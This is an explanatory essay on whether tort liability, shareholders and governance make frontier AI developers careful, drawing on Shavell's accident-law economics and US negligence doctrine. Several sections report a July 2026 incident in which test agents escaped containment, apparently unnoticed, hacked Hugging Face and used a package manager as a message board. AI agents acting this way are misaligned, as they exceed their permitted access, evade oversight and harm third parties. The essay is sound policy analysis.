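# Liability, shareholders and corporate governance as safety mechanisms for frontier AI developers

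## The claim that existing incentives are enough

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that wants these companies to be careful can regulate them by setting safety rules they must follow whether or not anyone has been harmed. It can also rely on private incentives, which are a company's reasons to be careful apart from safety regulation. Injured people may sue, shareholders may sell, customers may leave, insurers may refuse cover, and the company's own directors may stop a dangerous project. In September 2026 several American officials and executives argued that private incentives are already enough, or nearly enough, to make developers careful.

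They were answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the leading developers to slow down together and asking the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so they could discuss safety with one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but President Trump rejected it, as Wright reported in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (2026).

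### Sacks, Bessent and Huang

David Sacks replied first, in a post on X dated 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar until earlier in the year. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI, which he considers a duopoly at the frontier, could slow down whenever they liked, without needing a suspension of antitrust law or "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He also argued that they had selfish reasons to slow down. "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack," he wrote, adding that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face breach, he thought, giving up some raw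 power for reliability was "simply good business".

In the CBS News interview *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks put the same view more bluntly: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He also said that the risks were manageable and that he did not want development to stop. He did not rule out regulation permanently, and wrote in his post that one attraction of a slower pace was "breathing room for a more intelligent conversation about regulation".

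On 15 September, Representative Juan Vargas asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the House Financial Services Committee what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent replied that developers should not be exempt from liability, and said they were requesting such an exemption. He said the "best way" to make AI safe was to hold its creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. On CNBC on 21 September, he called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management and said of the developers, "They can slow down any time they want to," as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026).

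Bessent described the request imprecisely. Amodei had asked for relief from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and an antitrust waiver would not by itself stop anyone from suing Anthropic over an injury. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for very large harms, so the charge fits its lobbying better than it fits Amodei's essay. Bessent called liability the "best way", but a person can rank it first among safety measures without thinking it sufficient. His own department is also taking measures outside the courts. He told the committee that the Treasury had been working on safety "nonstop" since Anthropic released its Mythos model, and it oversees, with the federal cybersecurity agency, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

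Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said different things in different settings. In June he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, 2026). By mid-September he opposed new laws and regulations. "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," he said, according to Business Today. He argued that companies should run as fast as they can, pause when a system seems to be getting out of control, fix it and continue.

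Huang gave his fullest statement in an interview with Ezra Klein for a New York Times podcast, published on 23 September. He denied being against regulation. "I’m saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. He objected to developers who asked for new rules while also seeking relief from antitrust or product liability law. He was open to more regulation of particular products, and said the federal road-safety regulator should fill any gaps in the rules for robo-taxis, CNA reported in *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. He also backed outside safety auditors, as Dina noted in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026).

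Most of this is consistent if Huang accepts rules for products that contain AI but thinks a separate body of law for AI is unnecessary. Such product rules would leave a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. OpenAI had not sold them to anybody, so neither a rule for robo-taxis nor the advice to hold back an unready product would have covered them. For experiments that nobody can contain, Huang said "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage would be too great and the civil and perhaps criminal liability "incredible". Shutting down a lab is more drastic than most safety rules, and if a developer refused to close, someone with legal authority would have to force it to.

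Both Huang and Sacks have money at stake. Nvidia sells enormous quantities of chips to the leading AI developers, so rules that slowed them could also slow Nvidia's growth. The Hungarian report *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (Origo, 2026) makes this point and rightly adds that it does not refute Huang's argument. In September, Nvidia also bought Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known breach. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and has invested in technology companies including SpaceX, whose AI unit competes with the two developers he was criticising. Amodei and Altman have interests of their own, since regulation they helped to design might burden their rivals more than themselves. These interests are a reason to check each person's premises carefully, but they do not affect whether the premises are true.

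### Khan's different use of the same point

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency) under President Biden, agrees with Huang and Sacks that the law already reaches AI companies. On the weekend of Sacks's post, she wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She argued that releasing an agent without adequate means to detect and stop it when it goes wrong could count as an "unfair or deceptive" practice under the commission's founding statute, and that officials could in some cases pursue chief executives personally. She also thinks new rules for AI should accompany enforcement of existing ones, according to the Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products* (2026).

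Khan was more direct in *Slippery slop*, her op-ed at the end of the month. She wrote that "Congress will need to legislate" and suggested mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. In an interview on 1 October, which WBOI published as *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she called the voluntary safety accord that AI executives had just signed at the White House "laughably toothless".

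A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express described Huang, Sacks and Khan as an unlikely coalition behind the idea that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue. They agree on that idea, but Khan raised it to argue that officials should start enforcing the law now, without waiting for Congress, while Sacks raised it to argue that developers need no approval process. Both positions are compatible with existing law applying to AI companies, so agreement on that point does not resolve their differences.

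### The legal terms

Several of these statements depend on terms with exact meanings. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test, breaks into a hospital's computers and deletes records, and this harms patients.

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The patients and the hospital would probably sue in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. They would have to show that a careful developer would have foreseen this kind of escape and isolated the test better. Under strict liability they would not have to show this, because a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Product liability, the term Sacks used, is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. It may be strict or close to negligence, depending on the place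 and the type of defect. Constantin pointed out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

Economists would call the patients' injuries an externality, which is a harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity causing it. Here the developer's managers decided how to run the test. An award of damages makes the company pay for the injuries, in the hope that managers who expect such awards will take more care beforehand.

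Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, whatever the company owes. If the hospital's losses exceeded everything the developer had, the developer's shareholders would not have to make up the difference. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Directors do not owe that duty to the patients, so it gives them reason to protect patients mainly because an accident would cost the company money.

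### Five premises

Neither Sacks nor Huang set out the argument in full in these remarks, and Bessent gave only its conclusion. Put together from the pieces they supplied, it needs five things to be true:

1. A court would hold the developer liable for the harm.
2. The developer could pay, so the threat is as large as the harm.
3. Shareholders and directors turn that threat into safer decisions.
4. Management can see and control the risk.
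5. Competition does not outweigh the threat.

Sacks asserted the first premise when he wrote of massive exposure, and Khan's reading of the law supports it. The legal experts who spoke to the Times were more guarded. Courts have barely begun to deal with AI systems that act against their makers' instructions. The experts thought a developer could well be liable if its agent hacked another company during a test. Negligence depends on what the defendant could foresee, so they were less sure about a model that does something harmful for the first time. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said of such a case, "You have the possibility of victims without perpetrators."

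The people whose argument depends on the second premise give it the least attention. The premise is easy to accept for a chatbot that injures one user, but harder to accept for a catastrophe. "Massive" and "incredible" describe the size of a liability but don't establish whether the developer could pay it. In his CNBC interview, Bessent imagined developers who admit to a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" and then ask the government to take on their liability, and he refused them. His refusal is understandable, but an extinction would leave no plaintiff or court, so the liability he wanted to preserve could never be collected.

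Huang touched on the third premise when he named shareholders among the people with something to lose. But he also told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI developers put 80% into capability. He expects the developers' balance to reverse, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. These are one executive's rough estimates. If they are close to right, the market forces he had described a week or so earlier as "already there" have not yet produced the division of effort he considers normal. They may work with a delay or be weaker than he supposes.

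Huang and Sacks are confident about the fourth premise. Huang treats the July breach as two engineering problems. The testers should have isolated the agents properly (containment), and the agents should have had clear limits on how they pursued their goals (alignment). The Times reported that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without the company's knowledge, which suggests that management could not see the risk in time. But it also reported that employees had raised concerns about the security of the company's tests and that the company had ignored them. If that is right, some people at OpenAI saw the danger and the information did not change what the company did, so the third premise failed as much as the fourth.

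The fifth premise produced the sharpest disagreement in the Klein interview. Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI developers warned that rivalry strongly discourages any one developer from slowing down alone. Huang disagreed, saying "These are companies with agency" and that nobody was forcing them to launch untested products. He is right that a chief executive can always decline to launch. But the employees were describing the disadvantage of declining when rivals do not, and a company may be unlikely to accept that disadvantage even though it is free to.

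The argument works only if all five premises are true of the same harm. A developer that is certain to lose in court still has a weak reason to take care if it could pay only a small part of the damages. The same is true of a developer that could pay in full but whose managers do not know what its systems are doing. The argument may therefore succeed for defective chatbots but fail for an attack on a national payments system.

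### The strong and the weak conclusion

People who argue for holding AI companies liable reach two different conclusions. Some conclude that private incentives are enough and no new safety rules are needed, while others make the weaker claim that liability is a useful addition to regulation.

In mid-September Huang stated the strong conclusion almost word for word, although by 23 September he was applying it to AI in general and making an exception for particular products. Sacks holds it for the present but leaves the longer term open. Bessent's position is close to theirs. He has opposed exemptions from liability and told developers to take responsibility for themselves, and he serves a president who says he already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. But in September Bessent was arguing against weakening liability, and someone who wanted much stricter regulation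 could make the same argument.

Khan holds the weak version, and so does Gary Marcus, a writer and longstanding critic of the AI industry. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Marcus agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but complained that people on what he called the technolibertarian right were treating this as an argument against regulation. He wrote that this "simply doesn't follow", and he is right about the logic. Showing that liability helps does not show that nothing else is needed, unless one also establishes all five premises for the harms that regulation is meant to prevent. But Marcus overstated his own side when he called liability "pointless" without the right regulation. Khan notes that several judges have already allowed lawsuits against AI companies to proceed under existing law, which suggests that the law has some force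 even before Congress acts.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen liability by statute. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that day that lawmakers might have to clarify how liability applies to AI agents, though he saw no need for "an entirely new system". Like Huang and Sacks, these senators talk about incentives, but their position conflicts with the strong conclusion, because a new statute would be unnecessary if existing law already gave developers enough reason to be careful.

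## How liability is supposed to make a company careful, and whether it does

An economic theory supports the belief that lawsuits make companies careful. Legal scholars, notably Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, began the economic analysis of accident law around 1970, and economists then gave it a mathematical form. The theory's central result is that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the best level of care without being told which precautions to take. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits John Brown with first proving this in 1973. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the later theory, including the conditions under which this result fails.

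The theory defines the best level of care as the one that minimizes the sum of what a company spends on precautions and the expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss, so a 10% chance of losing $100,000 counts as $10,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to test an AI agent that could escape and do $10 billion of damage. The developer can spend nothing, $50 million, $200 million or $600 million on safety, and each increase makes the accident less likely. The figures are invented, but the method follows Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002).

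| Safety spending | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Developer's cost if it pays for one harm in four | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000m | $1,000m | $250m | $1,000m |
| $50m | 6% | $600m | $650m | $200m | $650m |
| $200m | 3% | $300m | $500m | $275m | $200m |
| $600m | 2.5% | $250m | $850m | $662.5m | $600m |

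Spending $200 million on care gives the lowest total cost, $500 million including expected harm. Raising spending from $50 million to $200 million removes $300 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million, so it is worth doing. Raising it again to $600 million costs another $400 million and removes only $50 million. A 3% chance of a $10 billion accident remains even at the best level of care, because the theory defines that level as the one with the lowest total cost rather than the one with the fewest accidents.

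Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Its costs are therefore its safety spending plus all of the expected harm, so it spends $200 million on safety out of self-interest. The court only has to measure the damage and does not need to know what the precautions cost or how well they work.

If only one harm in four leads to a paid claim, because victims cannot find out who harmed them or cannot prove it, the developer's expected payments fall to a quarter of the expected harm. Its cheapest choice is then to spend $50 million, which brings its total cost, including expected payments, to $200 million. The probability of an accident rises from 3% to 6%, and the expected cost to everyone from $500 million to $650 million.

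Awards that are too small have the same effect as missing claims. Shavell notes that courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so awards for children and elderly people are low. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that American damages for a death leave out what life was worth to the person who died.

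Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts these leaks into one formula. The company chooses its safety spending *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The company pays the harm or everything it has, whichever is smaller. Its incentive is complete only if *q* is 1 and *y* is at least as large as *h*. In the example *q* is one quarter, and the company can pay in full.

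### Negligence and the Hand formula

American courts apply negligence more often than strict liability, so they have to decide how much care was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

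For a single precaution, P in the formula is the amount by which that precaution lowers the probability. Raising spending from $50 million to $200 million lowers the probability by three percentage points, so P times L is $300 million. That exceeds the B of $150 million, so failing to spend the extra money is negligent. Raising spending from $200 million to $600 million has a B of $400 million and a P times L of $50 million, so a court that follows Hand would not require it. Reasonable care, or "due care", therefore means spending $200 million, which also minimises total cost.

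Under negligence, a developer that spends this $200 million on precautions pays nothing more if the accident happens anyway. Its total cost is lower than it would be at any other level of spending. Negligence and strict liability therefore lead to the same precautions, as long as the court sets the standard correctly and can see what the developer did.

Negligence is also somewhat more robust when some claims go unpaid, because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing. Suppose one harm in three leads to payment. Under strict liability, the developer still spends only $50 million on precautions, because its total cost, including expected liability, is then $250 million, compared with $300 million if it spends $200 million on precautions. Under negligence, it spends the $200 million and owes nothing more, because spending $50 million would still bring its total cost to $250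 million. If one harm in four leads to payment, the two choices cost the same under negligence, and if payment is any rarer, the developer chooses the cheaper precautions. The advantage disappears if courts often misjudge how careful a developer was.

Victims can take precautions too. A hospital can keep backups and repair known flaws in its software, but it has less reason to do so if it expects full compensation for every attack. In a small example from Shavell, care by the injurer alone lowers total costs from 15 to 13, and care by both sides lowers them to 11. Courts usually address this problem by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims. With that defence available, strict liability can give both sides a reason to take care.

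### Care and the amount of activity

The two rules differ more in their effect on how much of a dangerous activity a company undertakes. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares them on this point. A driver chooses both how fast and how many miles to drive. Similarly, a developer chooses how securely to run each test and how many to run, and it can postpone a test until better safety tools exist.

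Suppose the test in the example is worth $350 million to the developer before it pays for safety or damage. Under negligence, the developer spends $200 million on due care, expects no liability and goes ahead, gaining $150 million. But the test leaves $300 million of expected harm for others, so its full cost is $500 million and it makes society $150 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would face the full cost, so it would cancel or postpone the test. The more harm remains after reasonable care, the more excess activity negligence allows, so this problem matters most for the most dangerous technologies.

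This weakens Sacks and Bessent's argument that liability gives companies a reason to slow down. Slowing down mostly means doing less of the activity, and negligence law gives a company little reason to do that once it is taking reasonable care. A court could in principle find that a test was so dangerous that nobody should have run it. But courts seldom judge how much of an activity is reasonable, and Shavell suggests that they would have trouble working it out.

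Negligence also misses precautions that a court cannot see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff watch an agent during a long test. Lawyers can demand a company's emails and logs, so they would probably learn more about the developer than about the driver. But a record that somebody opened a log does not prove they read it properly. Strict liability gives the company reason to improve even the precautions that outsiders cannot check.

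American courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. They generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this is an error because it exempts common activities however much harm they do. Only a few companies train frontier models, so training them might count as uncommon. Businesses that use AI agents could more easily argue that their activity is common.

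### The case for relying on liability

In the AXRP interview, Weil argues that the government does not need to know which steps make an AI system safe. He doubts that anyone knows yet, and he expects officials to have trouble matching the leading developers' expertise. Liability leaves the problem with the companies best placed to solve it and makes them pay if they fail. It can also affect whether they release a system at all. If a developer is not confident that a model is safe, Weil wants it to have a reason to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to inspect how the model works.

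Tort law also covers activities that no legislator thought of. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. About two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The general duty of care already applied to such accidents, whereas a regulator in 2024 would have had to foresee them and write a rule.

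van der Merwe and colleagues give further reasons to value lawsuits. A court judges a particular case after the harm, when more is known about the technology. Many courts in many states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, though a rich industry can still lobby legislatures to limit liability. And because courts usually treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, the threat of a lawsuit can push a company beyond the official minimum.

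This case is strong, but its best argument applies mainly to strict liability. To decide whether a developer was negligent, a court must decide which precautions were worth taking. Shavell therefore groups negligence with regulation among the methods that work badly when public officials lack information. A court has the advantage of judging one accident with evidence from both sides, but it still needs information that Weil says the government does not need. Weil proposes treating the training and release of advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Without such a change, a developer that takes ordinary care has much less reason to wait the extra six months.

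Strict liability can discourage worthwhile innovation when some of the benefits go to people who do not pay for them. Suppose the $350 million test would also bring $200 million of benefits to others, perhaps because rival companies learn from it. The total benefit of $550 million exceeds the full cost of $500 million, but a strictly liable developer would cancel the test because it would bear the full cost and receive only $350 million of the benefit. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that, where innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator, the government should sometimes set safety standards in advance and let companies that meet them escape liability wholly or partly. Weil, by contrast, accepts that some safety rules may be useful but wants legislation to state expressly that they leave tort liability in place.

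Which of them is right for AI depends on whether a developer's spillovers are mostly benefits or mostly risks. The benefits may dominate for a model that helps find new drugs, but it is hard to see how they would for a badly isolated test of a model's hacking skills.

### Liability compared with regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. He concluded that liability suits the ordinary accidents that tort law mostly deals with, while serious hazards to health or the environment also call for direct regulation.

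Developers know far more than officials about their own models, test environments and monitoring, and this is the factor that most strongly favours liability. But a company responds to its own estimate of the risk. If the developer in the worked example thought every accident was a quarter as likely as it really was, it would spend $50 million, the same as a company that pays for one harm in four, even if it were certain to pay for every harm. Weil himself says that the leading developers do not really know how to build safe systems.

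A well-informed regulator could know more than any one developer about dangers common to the whole industry, even though developers know more about the details of their own systems. It could collect reports of near-accidents from all of them, or receive intelligence about who is trying to steal their models. Shavell extends his model to a case in which only the regulator knows one element of the risk. In that case, regulation can correct for companies that underestimate the risk.

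Judged only by a company's ability to pay, liability is an adequate deterrent for small harms but a weak one for the largest, because the company has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss it could never pay.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit varies just as much with the kind of harm. The July breach had a known victim and a known developer. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Even a victim who finds out may face a developer, a company that adapted the model and another that sold access to it, all blaming one another. Some harms, such as election interference, are not the physical injury or property damage that courts mostly compensate. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because it would otherwise be enormous or have no clear bounds.

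Delay weakens the threat further. A final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim is filed. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, a certain payment of $10 billion in ten years is equivalent to paying about $3.9 billion today. Delay has drawbacks for the defendant too, since a long lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing. But the executives who decide how carefully to run a test may have left the company by the time of the judgment.

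Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because nobody has to pay for courts and lawyers until harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. The saving is largest when accidents are rare and the activity is widespread. Frontier AI accidents may be rare, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the $10 billion accident in the example. Lawsuits by millions of victims could easily cost more than the inspections.

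The small number of developers also weakens a standard objection to regulation. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell companies apart and has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. With so few frontier developers, a regulator could examine each one separately, although it might still choose the wrong precautions.

In the model, liability alone is best only if someone is certain to sue after every harm and the company can always pay in full. If either condition fails moderately, it is best to combine liability with regulation. The regulator can then set a lower minimum safety standard than it would without liability, and the companies that pose the greatest risks exceed it because they fear lawsuits. If the conditions fail badly, liability adds nothing to regulation, because no company fears lawsuits enough to exceed the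 minimum.

In this model, private incentives are enough only if both conditions hold. The first fails when passwords are stolen from thousands of people who never learn the cause, and the second fails in a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should have a secondary role, and they would choose regulation if they had to choose one. Their preference for regulation seems right for large or untraceable harms, given the obstacles to suing that they list. It is less obviously right for ordinary injuries, where a regulator might spend years writing rules for problems that a few successful lawsuits would correct.

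### What happened when liability changed

If the theory is right, more liability should mean fewer accidents. Researchers cannot assign liability to companies at random, so they mostly study changes in the law or compare people who can sue with similar people who cannot.

Medicine has produced the most evidence. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals give better care when they face a greater risk of lawsuits. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence. Of 16 studies of childbirth, nine found no significant link with outcomes and seven found limited evidence. These results give little support to the idea that lawsuits make people much safer. But most of the studies compared somewhat more liability with somewhat less, so they cannot show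 what would happen if patients had no right to sue.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, came closer to that question. Active-duty US service members could not sue over treatment at military hospitals, but family members treated there could. The researchers compared these groups and also used the closure of some military hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones where everyone could sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5% without measurably worsening patients' health. The threat of lawsuits apparently led doctors to provide more care without making patients noticeably safer.

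Insurance probably explains part of this. A doctor's insurer usually pays the damages, and the premium often depends more on the doctor's specialty and location than on how careful the doctor is. According to Shavell's survey, insurance preserves the incentive to take care if insurers can observe precautions and charge careful customers less, and weakens it otherwise. Doctors also face licensing boards and hospital rules, and most do not want to injure patients, so lawsuits may add little.

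Evidence from road accidents gives liability more support. From the 1970s a number of American states adopted no-fault car insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and people with less serious injuries lose the right to sue. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data for all the states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the reduction in liability raised road deaths by about 6%. Researchers disagree about this effect. In 1986, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund re-analysed an earlier study that had also found more deaths, and they found no such increase. The effect is also hard to isolate, because the laws differed from state to state and road deaths were changing for many other reasons. Even a modest effect would be notable, because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes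 that could kill them.

Studies of companies have focused more on innovation than on safety. In the early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material, after the implants' manufacturer went bankrupt. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines the sharp rise in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers for implants, comparing changes in innovation in the affected technologies with changes in unaffected ones. Innovation in implants fell substantially, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The burden therefore fell on implant makers further down the supply chain, which depended on suppliers that now had a reason to leave the market.

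In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) combined records of product liability lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device makers. They found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred, whether or not they had been sued themselves. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not patent less.

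Both studies suggest that companies react strongly to liability, but neither measured whether patients became safer. A fall in new products could mean that companies held back dangerous devices, as they should in theory, or that patients lost useful ones, and counts of patents and new products cannot distinguish between the two.

The findings differ partly because the studies cover different kinds of defendants. An insured doctor loses little money from one more claim, while a materials supplier like DuPont, with small sales to implant makers, can avoid the risk by refusing to sell. A frontier developer is more like the companies in these studies than like a doctor or a driver, because it has lawyers and finance staff who can estimate its exposure. But training capable models is its main business, so it cannot avoid the risk as easily as DuPont could.

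If an AI developer could not pay, plaintiffs might sue a richer supplier, as in the implant cases. For AI, that could be a company that provided the developer's computing power or chips, so Huang's own company, Nvidia, might be among the defendants.

The device studies are a reasonable guide to ordinary injuries from released AI products, and they suggest that lawsuits will change which products companies sell. They are a much weaker guide to rare disasters. Doctors, drivers, device makers and their insurers can use many earlier claims to estimate what an accident would cost them. A developer deciding whether to spend $50 million or $200 million on isolating a test has almost no such record, so its decision depends heavily on how seriously its managers take an accident that has never happened.

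## When American law would hold an AI developer liable

The first of the five premises is that a court would hold the developer liable for the harm. American law has no single answer, because each state has its own tort law, judges develop most of it case by case, and few have ruled on general-purpose AI. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that currently clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability and strict liability may also apply, depending on questions the courts have not settled.

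The chances of holding a developer liable also depend heavily on how the harm came about, even when the losses are the same. The hospital in the earlier example could lose its records, and its patients could suffer for it, in three ways. In the first, an agent escapes from a developer's test and deletes the records. In the second, a criminal with an ordinary subscription gets a developer's model to write ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, and uses it on the hospital. In the third, the developer has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a stranger has removed the safeguards and posted the altered copy online, and the criminal uses that copy instead.

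### An agent that escapes from a test

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports how speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event applied these elements to rogue agents.

The patients could easily show that the developer owed them a duty of care, even if it had sold the hospital nothing. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

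A plaintiff suing over the July breach would question OpenAI's precautions as the panel did, asking whether it isolated its training environment properly, monitored the agents, and acted quickly once it discovered what they were doing. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told the panel that the agents had used a software package manager as a message board during a training run between May and July, and a plaintiff would ask why nobody stopped them sooner. Courts treat a departure from industry custom as strong evidence of negligence, but the customs for testing frontier agents are still forming, so both sides would rely heavily on expert witnesses.

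Plaintiffs would also rely on the company's own files. Written warnings from employees, like those OpenAI reportedly ignored, could show a jury that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe and colleagues both point out that this gives developers a bad incentive, because a company that investigates its risks thoroughly and records its findings is also producing evidence for the people who may sue it.

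A plaintiff may not need to explain what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Ramakrishnan wants judges to adopt a similar rule for AI models. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. He expects victims of very bad behaviour could usually find such evidence anyway, but having to look for it makes lawsuits more expensive and settlements smaller.

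The developer's best defense is that nobody could have foreseen the escape, but that argument has been less plausible since July 2026. Courts generally ask whether a careful company would have foreseen this kind of harm, not every step that led to it. Having read about the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could hardly say it had never considered that an agent might break into another company's computers. Causation is also fairly simple, because no outsider chose to attack the hospital.

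The hospital's own claim may fail because of the type of harm it suffered. With narrow exceptions, a company has no duty to avoid causing strangers financial loss that does not follow from physical injury or damage to their property. The patients were physically hurt, so this rule does not bar their claims. The hospital would have to argue that deleted records are damaged property, and courts have disagreed about whether data counts. A business that had only lost customers and paid security consultants might recover nothing, although many cyberattacks cause losses of that kind. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model does something closely resembling serious human wrongdoing. A break-in would qualify, but courts have not yet adopted his proposal.

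Product liability is little help to either of them, because the developer has not sold or distributed an agent it is still testing. That limits the massive product-liability exposure Sacks warned developers about. Ramakrishnan notes that even if courts classify AI models as products, product liability will not cover harm from a company's internal use of them.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits an escape better than the other two cases, because the developer is the one carrying on the dangerous activity. The *Third Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in "common usage".

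If Huang is right that proper isolation would have prevented the July breach, the first condition is hard to meet. The failure to isolate the agents would be good evidence of negligence, but it would also suggest that reasonable care makes such tests safe enough for the developer to avoid strict liability. On strict liability, a plaintiff would do better to argue that nobody yet knows how to contain the most capable agents reliably, as many AI safety researchers believe.

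The small number of frontier developers helps a plaintiff argue that frontier development is not in common usage. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that it could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, though they warned that courts are reluctant to add activities to that category. Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, now expects the argument to become harder as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities. The older *Second Restatement*, which treats common usage as only one of six factors, would give a judge more discretion. Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

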